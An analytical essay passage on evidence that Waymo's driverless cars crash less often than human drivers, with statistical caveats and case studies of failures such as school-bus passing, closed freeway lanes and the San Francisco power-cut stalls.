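This method's main weakness is its reliance on judgement. The researchers excluded 308 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor, and including them all would have put Waymo's rate well above the human one. For the two rates to be equal, the researchers would have to have been wrong about 139 of the 308. That seems unlikely, since only 16 per cent of the crashes they classed as minor, across all companies, had any recorded police involvement.

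Teoh and colleagues also judged who had contributed most to each crash, and found that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of Waymo's 64 crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind about 40 per cent less often, but that difference could be due to chance. If these judgements are right, Waymo's cars cause crashes at a rate further below the human rate than the headline figure suggests.

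### Why the results differ between cities

The reduction averaged 68 per cent but varied widely between cities. Teoh and colleagues found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, though that result is based on two crashes in about half a million miles. Waymo's later figures for Austin, from 21 million miles, show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes.

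The disagreement over San Francisco is harder to dismiss, because Waymo drives a lot there and reports its best result for injury crashes there, a reduction of 90 per cent. Most of the disagreement is about how often human drivers crash. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the difference, but without it Waymo's benchmark would still be about 4.6. Teoh and colleagues' figure also covers a much larger area, including Oakland and surrounding places, whereas Waymo's is weighted towards the streets its cars use most. The two teams used different sources for mileage, and Teoh and colleagues noticed a sudden change in the official San Francisco mileage for 2024 that may be an error.

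Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the right one, since its cars stayed in the dense northern end of the peninsula in those years. But Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, is also 47 per cent lower than the IIHS human rate. The true reduction is likely to be larger, because Waymo's rate counts every alleged injury, while the IIHS rate includes only crashes reported to the police and covers many easier roads.

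### Other companies

These findings cannot be extended to other operators. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so the other companies' crash rates cannot be calculated. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports to NHTSA, but it compares the mix of crash types, not crash rates.

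There is no comparable figure for Tesla's driverless taxis. Tesla publishes crash figures for its driver assistance, but those reflect the person and the software together. Even less data is available for Baidu and the other Chinese operators, because the American reporting rule doesn't apply on Chinese roads. To compare them with human drivers, an outside researcher would need their crash reports, their mileage and a benchmark for human drivers in the same Chinese cities.

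The best evidence about another company concerns Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Cruise had claimed 65 per cent fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Cruise and Waymo with Uber's human drivers in San Francisco, using data that the companies had to give to California's regulators. Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile than the Uber drivers, while Waymo's crashed less often.

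Chen and Shladover, of the University of California, Berkeley, thought the benchmark behind Cruise's claim might have counted some human crashes twice, and that its treatment of San Francisco made human drivers look worse. They also warned that they had too few driverless miles to settle whether either company was safer than human drivers. Even so, the episode is a good reason to distrust an operator's percentage until someone else has examined the benchmark. It also means the evidence for premise 1 is about Waymo, not about neural networks in cars generally.

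### What the comparison leaves out

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets only. The company has too few freeway miles to analyse separately, and in August 2026 it was still preparing to test driverless cars on Dallas freeways. Its service now runs in more than ten cities, but the published results cover five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow. Within those areas, the cars drive where Waymo has mapped the roads and decided they can operate. The figures therefore don't show how the cars would do on an icy rural road, or what would happen if they replaced every human driver in the country.

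These figures also combine several years of changing software. Jang, who studies how an insurer should price such cars, argues that each software release suddenly changes what is being insured, whereas the population of human drivers changes gradually. A good record in Phoenix also may not carry over to a new city with different junctions and more pedestrians. Jang built a model that estimates each city's crash rate partly from its own record and partly from the other cities' records. The model gave the city's own record a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, even though Waymo had driven 116 million miles in the four cities studied. Even a large total can leave little data for each city and software version. Waymo's results have stayed consistent as it has expanded, including 87 per cent fewer injury crashes in Atlanta, which is some reassurance.

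Two other possible biases are modest. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined were empty, so fewer people could be injured. That must account for some of the reduction in injuries, but not for the 82 per cent drop in airbag deployments, since airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside. Time of day probably biases the comparison against Waymo. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41 per cent of Waymo's reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent for human drivers. This suggests that Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, which the benchmark doesn't adjust for.

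All the crash rates, including those in the IIHS study, depend on mileage that Waymo supplies. But an error would have to be very large to reverse the result. Waymo's cars would match the human benchmark for injury crashes only if they had driven about 49 million miles instead of 271 million. An error that large would be hard to hide, because California also collects mileage from companies that carry passengers in driverless cars.

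The choice of human drivers for the comparison matters more. The benchmark averages everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers as well, but nobody can calculate the sober crash rate properly without knowing how many miles drunk drivers cover. Teoh and colleagues regard both comparisons as legitimate. A comparison with the average shows what happens when a Waymo replaces a typical mile of human driving, but not whether the car drives better than a careful, attentive person.

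### What the mileage shows about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated the distance needed in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If deaths happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. So after n miles without a death, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time, so driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with that confidence, that their rate was lower.

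Waymo's 271 million miles are almost exactly that distance, and they included fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, near Phoenix, that September, a motorcyclist died after running into the back of another Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the years before. Waymo's city figures imply two crashes with serious or fatal injuries in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, so these two are probably among the three in the table. If so, Waymo's data include two or three fatal crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

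With two deaths, the 3 in Kalra and Paddock's formula becomes 6.3, and the upper limit on Waymo's rate is 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. With three deaths, the 3 becomes about 7.8 and the limit is 2.9. Both limits are more than twice the human rate of 1.09, so by that test Waymo has not shown that its cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers.

But the 1.09 figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's, because it counts deaths on all American roads, while Waymo's counts fatal crashes that one of its cars was in. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two cars in a fatal crash. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's cities were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo's cars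 drove.

Two or three fatal crashes is fewer than six, but the difference could be due to luck. Drivers who averaged six would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time, and three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. The record to June 2026 therefore suggests that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes, but does not quite establish it, and Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths. Three fatal crashes in about 350 million miles would be enough to pass the test against the IIHS rate. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week and should reach that total before the end of 2026. Another fatal crash would increase the mileage needed.

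The 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes doesn't show that deaths have fallen by about as much. That would follow only if a driverless car's rare failures were no deadlier than a person's, and a critic who worries about strange errors has no reason to assume so. For human drivers, roughly one in ten crashes with serious or fatal injuries is fatal, based on the IIHS death rate and Waymo's benchmark of 21 serious crashes per 100 million miles. For Waymo, it appears to be at least two out of three. Three crashes are too few to support much of a conclusion, particularly when other people ran into the Waymo in both of the known fatal ones.

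## The mistakes driverless cars make that human drivers rarely make

Premise 2 is about the kinds of mistakes a driverless car makes, which its crash rate doesn't show. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (November 2026; "ADS" means automated driving system), Doyeon Jang instead compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data.

Jang started with the crash reports that operators must send to NHTSA, each with a short written account. Removing duplicates and crashes off public roads left 2,450 crashes from 2021 to 2026. The human crashes came from NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes, which ends in 2024, so Jang could compare only 828 of the 2,450. In 456 of the 828, the company listed no driver at all, and all but one of these were Waymo's. Cruise listed its driverless cars as having a remote operator, and including crashes with a remote operator raises the number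 to 576. Jang ran the comparison with and without these crashes because a remote operator might have been steering.

The two sets of crashes were not directly comparable, because operators of driverless cars must report scrapes that most people would never mention to the police, and their accounts don't use the police's categories. Jang had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each account and assign the crash to a standard type, such as a rear-end crash. Jang then removed minor crashes in two ways. One method kept crashes with an injury, an airbag deployment or a towed vehicle. The other kept crashes that the model, following written rules, judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Jang also limited the human crashes to the kinds of road and setting in which driverless cars operate, and accepted a difference only if it appeared in every version of the comparison.

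Two differences met that standard. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For crashes that involve no other road user, such as running off the road or hitting a pole, the driverless share was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers, the two happen equally often.

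### Why a share is not a rate

A type of crash can make up a larger share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, even if driverless cars have fewer such crashes per mile. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes in ten million miles, 20 of them sideswipes, and driverless cars have 40 crashes over the same distance, 12 of them sideswipes. Sideswipes are then 30 per cent of the driverless cars' crashes and 20 per cent of the human drivers', because the driverless cars reduce other types of crash by a greater proportion.

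Teoh and colleagues' figures put Waymo's overall crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. In Jang's nearly all-Waymo group, single-vehicle crashes made up at most 0.42 times as large a share of all crashes as they did for human drivers. Together, these figures suggest that Waymo's cars had single-vehicle crashes at roughly an eighth of the human rate or less (0.32 × 0.42 ≈ 0.13). This estimate is rough because the two studies compared the cars with different human drivers.

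Drunk, tired and hurried people run off empty roads and misjudge left turns. Driverless cars make both mistakes less often, so other mistakes must make up a larger share of the ones they still make. Similarly, the errors that remain in image networks that outperform people are less familiar. But driverless cars could have a different mix of crashes from human drivers even if every crash were of an ordinary kind.

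The most suggestive pattern in Jang's data is that driverless cars were standing still in crashes much more often than human-driven vehicles. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was stationary in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for a human-driven vehicle in the same position. In crashes between vehicles going straight across each other's path, the figures were 20 per cent and 0.4 per cent. The driverless cars could have stopped to avoid a collision or stopped where nobody expected them to, and we can't tell which from the counts.

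Towing practices made driverless cars seem unusually prone to serious reversing crashes. Operators tow a driverless car whenever it can't resume driving itself, even after a scrape. As a result, when a tow of either vehicle was enough to make a crash count as serious, driverless cars seemed to have ten times the human share of reversing crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

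The language model is a weak point in the method, since it matched NHTSA's coded fields on crash type only 74 per cent of the time. For single-vehicle crashes, its errors made the finding look weaker, because it put too many driverless crashes in that category. Jang had no direct check for turns across another vehicle's path, but the model would have had to miss more than half of them to explain the difference. The companies' wording also affected the model. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the coded fields.

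An older study, Abdel-Aty and Ding's *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024), seemed to find a weakness in turning. It compared 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human drivers, matching accidents that happened in similar conditions. The automated vehicles did better in most situations, but they had accidents 5.25 times as often as human drivers at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as often when turning. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* explains, the older study combined driverless cars with driver assistance and did not separate turns across traffic from other turns, so the two papers' results can't be compared directly. Accident records alone also can't show whether a car drives badly at dusk or just drives more then.

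Neither study is well suited to finding strange errors, because both classify crashes by how vehicles collide, not why. A car that stops for a school bus and then drives off among the children won't appear in either study unless it hits someone. Reports of individual failures are better evidence for premise 2, but they can't show how common such failures are.

### A car that moved again with a pedestrian underneath

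The most serious of these failures involved a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw the pedestrian into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but ran the pedestrian over before stopping. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

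Cruise explained the second movement when it recalled 950 cars the following month. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it made the car pull over instead of staying where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that one of the car's cameras had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

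Human drivers sometimes drag people, occasionally much further than 20 feet, because they are fleeing or haven't noticed. The Cruise car, by contrast, had already stopped, and it moved again because of a rule meant to make a crash scene safer. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after many minor collisions, but it was disastrous here because the software had misidentified what had just happened.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It accused the company of withholding video of the dragging, which Cruise denied.

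### Cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo breaking this rule. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove away down the other side.

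NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The software had long included features to keep the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. These features caused no trouble at school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car forward to clear the road.

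A change to one part of the system made a previously harmless feature dangerous, and Waymo's engineers found the problem in October, after the cars had started passing buses more often. This resembles what Boiten feared, a fault introduced by retraining that goes unnoticed, though the recall report does not say whether the change involved retraining.

Waymo reported no collisions from this fault and 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that the Austin school district described, in a letter, a car that drove past a stopped school bus while a student was still in the road. The district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating near schools. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the company refused.

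By 17 November 2025, Waymo had installed a software correction in all 3,067 affected cars. The district recorded another violation on 1 December, and NTSB is investigating two more in Austin, on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the agency's filing. Waymo replies that its cars have received no citations since March.

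Even if most of the incidents came after the software was corrected, the correction may have made them much less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while NHTSA had up to a year of later driving to examine. If there were 10 incidents in the first two months and 15 in the next twelve, most would have come after the correction, but the monthly rate would have fallen from five to just over one. The later incidents could also have a different cause, and the query is meant to establish whether they do. Still, a driver who has been told about a school bus should not need to be told again, and the January incidents happened two months after Waymo thought it had solved the problem.

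People also pass stopped school buses, so often that many American districts mount cameras on their buses to catch them. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers do it before deciding on the recall, but the recall report gives no figure, so it is unclear whether Waymo's cars do it more often than people. The way the cars came to do it is unusual, though. A human driver who passes a school bus may not have noticed it or may not want to wait, but is unlikely to have stopped and then set off again out of courtesy.

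### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone. The same thing happened five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, but on 18 May seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane and into active roadworks. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

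Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could drive themselves on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company says the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. Either way, the car could drive at speed through a place where people were working. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving from 25 June, and had updated every car by 29 June.

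The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo said the US 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

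Human drivers also drive into roadworks, and sometimes kill workers. If seven of them went through the same line of cones on the same day, an investigator would suspect a problem with the cones. But these seven cars ran the same software, so their errors were probably one mistake repeated.

As with the school buses, Waymo knew about the mistake, changed the software and saw the same sort of failure again. This is stronger evidence than machine translation provides for premise 3, the claim that strange errors are hard to guard against. A car going 65 miles per hour on a freeway can't refuse unusual input as a translation program can, and closed lanes don't all look alike. Waymo could still reliably prevent these failures by keeping its cars off freeways.

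### A police traffic break and the November recalls

The day after the US 101 incidents, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, holding back the traffic behind them to keep the road ahead clear. Police cars usually do this by weaving slowly across the lanes. A Waymo tried to pass the police cars. Rivers writes that it briefly went onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, and mentions no collision. The coverage of the case does not explain the cause.

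Human drivers also occasionally try to get around a traffic break, because they are impatient or don't understand what the police car is doing. Most drivers would work it out, or at least copy the cars around them. The Waymo's mistake resembles that of a newcomer who knows the written rules but has never seen this procedure.

The official response came quickly, though the public learned of it later:

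- On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The ban covers both the company's commercial permit and its permit for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).
- On 17 November, the DMV announced the ban. Waymo's pause on freeway driving everywhere else became public the same day, as Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported. It affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin.
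- On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, which it announced the next day. Rivers puts the number of cars at 4,488, apparently the whole driverless fleet.

One of the recalls concerns closed freeway lanes and lists the 11 incidents since the start of October, none of which caused a collision or injury. The other concerns intersections where a police officer is directing traffic, because some cars stopped for the officer's hand signals but did not stay stopped. Waymo had already corrected that fault when it filed the recall, but on 30 November it was still working on a software fix for the closed lanes. The California ban will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

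None of these freeway incidents would change the crash comparison with human drivers, because it covers only surface streets and counts only collisions. A car could drive through roadworks every week and still have a perfect record by that measure if it never hit anything.

### Which of the errors are strange

A strange error is unexpected and rare among competent people, but some of Waymo's failures are common and predictable human mistakes. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, according to NHTSA. The child had minor injuries. A better driver might have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time, but human drivers have long hit children in this way. Waymo's May 2026 recall was also for a familiar mistake. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow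 down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. People drive into floodwater so often that the US National Weather Service has a slogan warning against it.

The mistakes with closed lanes, hand signals and the traffic break are better described as incompetence. Competent drivers seldom make them, so the first condition holds. But they are unsurprising, because cones and police officers' gestures are temporary arrangements that override the usual rules and vary from place to place. An examiner would fail a learner for the same mistakes without finding them mysterious. Anyone testing a driverless car would think to try these situations.

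I would count the two remaining cases, the Cruise car and the school buses, as strange under the definition, though I am less confident about the buses. In both cases the car correctly stopped, but then the software moved it for a reason that would have been good in another situation. A person who has stopped for children knows why they stopped, and therefore knows when it is safe to go. The software could get the first decision right and the second wrong because it did not base both on a single understanding of the scene.

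Whether an error looks like one a human driver would make depends partly on how much detail the description includes. Passing a stopped school bus is a common human offence, but it looks unusual if the description adds that the car drove past the children to get out of the bus's way. Some of the closed-lane incidents might also look strange if Waymo disclosed which hazards its software was avoiding when it steered the cars between the cones.

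Premise 2 is therefore true of driverless cars. Cruise's error caused severe injuries, but Waymo's strange errors have not been its most harmful. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault, and the only Waymo failure described here that hurt someone was the Santa Monica collision, which was also the most ordinary.

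## When a lower average settles the matter and when it does not

If harm is what counts, the oddness of a driverless car's errors seems irrelevant, because a baffling crash is no worse for its victim than a drunk driver's crash. We can estimate how much harm a fleet will do by multiplying the miles it will drive in each set of conditions by its rate of harm in those conditions, then adding up the results. The strangeness of the errors doesn't affect this calculation, so a low crash rate settles the matter if the miles it was measured over resemble the miles the car will drive.

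Keeping such a car off the road also does harm. In a critique of Kalra and Paddock's mileage calculation, the website Driverless Future points out that regulators can err by approving a car that is not safe enough or by holding back one that is. If they hold back a car that is safe enough, people who would have ridden in it drive themselves, and some of them crash.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that more matters than the total number of deaths. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that every American car becomes driverless overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, and every car that hits one is speeding and has just run a red light. Koopman expects the public to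 reject this outcome and thinks they would have good reason to.

Many people would agree, but the example is about who dies. Speeding through a red light is among the most familiar errors a driver can make, so the example doesn't help someone who objects to the cars' errors because they are odd. It also rules out fixing the defect, though engineers would have little trouble finding one that killed 10,000 people in exactly the same way.

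For someone who cares only about harm, strange errors matter if they make the measured average a poor predictor of future harm. That could happen if the car meets conditions missing from its driving record, one defect affects many cars at once, roads and other people are unprepared for the car's mistakes, or someone causes the mistakes on purpose.

### Conditions missing from the record

Suppose a driverless car has 0.2 times the human crash rate on 95 per cent of its miles, and nobody knows its rate on the other 5 per cent. On the familiar miles, it would have 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 times as many crashes as human drivers would have over all the miles. To match the human total, it would have to make up the remaining 0.81 on the unfamiliar miles, which means crashing 0.81 / 0.05 = 16.2 times as often as a person on those miles.

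That threshold depends much more on how common the unfamiliar conditions are than on how good the car is elsewhere. A car that never crashed on familiar miles would still lose its whole advantage if it crashed at 20 times the human rate on unfamiliar ones. The original car would lose its advantage at only 4.2 times the human rate if unfamiliar conditions made up 20 per cent of the miles instead of 5, and at about 80 times if they made up 1 per cent.

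The calculation also assumes that people crash equally often in both sets of conditions, which favors the car because ice and floodwater are hard for people too. If people crash three times as often in the unfamiliar conditions, the car's gain disappears once it crashes about six times as often as people do in those conditions.

Waymo would know within days if its cars did that badly on even 5 per cent of their miles. In its cities the human benchmark is about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, and 16 times that is about 61. Waymo's cars drive roughly 4 million miles a week, so 5 per cent of those miles at that rate would add about 12 injury crashes a week to the three or so it has now. The gain is therefore unlikely to disappear unnoticed in conditions that the cars meet every week. The greater danger is in conditions that they hardly ever meet, or that a company sends them into in large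 numbers without a trial.

An operator can also keep its cars away from conditions they handle badly, such as the flooded roads that led to Waymo's May 2026 recall. When a storm flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November, Waymo had already reduced its fleet, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* reports that one car still blocked a flooded intersection in San Francisco and that the water disabled another.

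This is a sensible precaution, and two stuck cars are a minor harm, but it limits what the average can show. Somebody who has to get home in the storm will drive or find a human driver, so a good record from a service that stops for floods doesn't show what would happen if driverless cars replaced all driving. Expansion also keeps exposing the cars to new conditions. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep encountering situations for which they have "no script" as Waymo spreads to 15 cities.

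### One fault in every car

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. One driver falling asleep does not cause others to do the same. Driverless cars that run the same software can share a fault, so many can fail in the same way on the same day.

Suppose human drivers in a region cause 100 serious crashes a year, and a driverless fleet doing the same driving causes 10, which prevents 90 a year. Now suppose the cars in the fleet share a fault that, when triggered, causes 1,000 serious crashes at once. One such disaster would offset about 11 years of prevented crashes (1,000 / 90). In the long run, the fleet does more harm than human drivers only if these disasters happen more often than about once every 11 years.

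It is very hard to check that the rate of disasters is below this threshold. If the disaster struck once in 11 years on average, the fleet would still have a 40 per cent chance of getting through its first ten years without one, and its record over those years would show 90 per cent fewer crashes. The formula Kalra and Paddock used for miles implies that it would take 33 years without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below the threshold.

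A larger fleet wouldn't necessarily shorten the wait. It would more quickly find faults that depend on an unusual junction or vehicle, but a fleet ten times as large doesn't experience ten times as many earthquakes. The usual calculations of how many miles are needed also assume that crashes happen independently, which isn't true of crashes from a shared fault. A shared fault is a plausible reason why a car with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have significantly more fatal ones, though Driverless Future argues that such a reason is very hard to find.

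Waymo's present fleet of about 4,500 cars is too small for a disaster of 1,000 serious crashes, since more than a fifth of the cars would have to crash before anybody stopped them. But with a fleet this small, fewer crashes would also be enough to cancel the safety gain. Over the distance Waymo now drives in a year, human drivers would have about 44 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and Waymo's cars would have about two at their past rate. A fault that caused such a crash in one in every hundred cars would add about 45, canceling roughly a year's gain.

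Such a fault would have to cause harm quickly, though, because an operator can take every car off the road at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. Waymo did something similar in November 2026, when it paused freeway driving everywhere. Taking a fleet off the road protects against any fault that gives some warning, provided the cars can stop without causing harm.

### The San Francisco power cut

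The clearest example so far of a shared failure involved cars that stopped when they should have kept going. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, the staff fell behind, and some cars sat waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

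Over those 11 hours, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the regulator's definition treats as needing outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. Some accounts mistakenly count each stop as a separate car. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area. Waymo says that not every stop was at a dark light, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

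The cars jammed traffic, and according to SFCTA, at least three of them also got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. SFCTA does not say whether the delay harmed a patient. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's representative conceded a "small number of instances" of obstruction. At a city hearing in March, the company declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

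A comparison of crash rates would not include any of this, yet a late ambulance can also kill. But Waymo's figures to June 2026 imply about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which far outweighs three obstructed emergency crews. An earthquake could be much worse, because, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out, hundreds of cars could freeze in a natural disaster, when far more people would need an ambulance.

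The cars stalled because too many of them needed help at the same time, not because a neural network misread a scene. Koopman, quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, called this an "operational management failure." Asking for confirmation is harmless when one car does it, so Waymo could have tested a single car for years without seeing the problem. Waymo adopted the practice early on and says it worked in smaller outages.

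The failure was still foreseeable, which counts against premise 3, the claim that strange errors are hard to guard against because nobody can foresee them. Two years earlier, in 2023, Cummings had described the same kind of failure in IEEE Spectrum, when 20 Cruise cars lost contact with their operations centre and caused a huge traffic jam. The company involved this time had not prepared for it on this scale.

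Waymo has since changed the system so that staff can mark a whole region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told the city hearing that cars at dark lights in such a region no longer need to contact anyone. That change did not help with traffic jams, and on 4 July 2026 dozens of Waymo's cars got stranded again in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed, though nobody reported an injury.

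### Roads and habits adapted to people

Brad Templeton, who worked on Google's self-driving car project in its early years, writes in *The paradox on robocar accidents* (2018) that every traffic safety rule and most road signs result from learning from accidents. When enough people misjudge a left turn, a "no left turn" sign goes up. Templeton adds that a robot doesn't need this sign, because it will not misjudge the speed of oncoming cars.

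Road signs and other safeguards were designed around the mistakes people make, so they don't cover some of the different mistakes a neural network makes. For example, a road crew that closes a lane with a row of cones relies on drivers to understand that they shouldn't drive between the cones.

Other road users have also adapted to human mistakes. Koopman notes that experienced drivers often compensate for the errors of 18-year-olds. They can do this because they recognise the signs. For example, someone who sees a car weaving late at night will guess that its driver is drunk and keep back. A car that stops for a school bus and then sets off again is harder to avoid, because a child who sees it stop will think it is safe to cross.

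Cummings gives the example of phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason and the driver behind may run into it. In 2023 Cummings wrote that self-driving cars seemed to have rear-end collisions at about twice the human rate. A later study by Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind no more often than they hit human drivers, and possibly less often.

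That result illustrates why this is the weakest of the four reasons to distrust the average. Waymo's record comes from driving on streets designed for people, among drivers and pedestrians with human habits. If the mismatch causes collisions involving Waymo's cars, the company's low collision count already includes them.

The mismatch could grow as driverless cars become more common. Nearly every vehicle a Waymo meets today has a human driver who can steer around it. If most of the cars on a street run the same software, the car that needs to compensate for an error may be prone to the same error. One video published with Wang's report shows three Waymos blocking a residential street. Two seem to have hit each other, and the third seems to have stopped because it sensed them. But people will also learn what to expect from driverless cars, and cities can mark closed lanes in ways the cars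 recognise more easily, so it isn't clear whether the mismatch will grow or shrink.

### Errors that somebody causes on purpose

A crash rate reflects how often dangerous situations come up by chance, but someone could also cause them deliberately. Researchers create adversarial examples by searching for inputs that make a network fail, and in principle an attacker could do the same. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) notes more generally that an attack can cause "long tail events", which are so extreme or unusual that ordinary experience hardly includes them. An attacker could then cause an error whenever they chose, even one that would otherwise happen only once in a billion miles. Since the cars share their software, a method that works on one may also work on the others.

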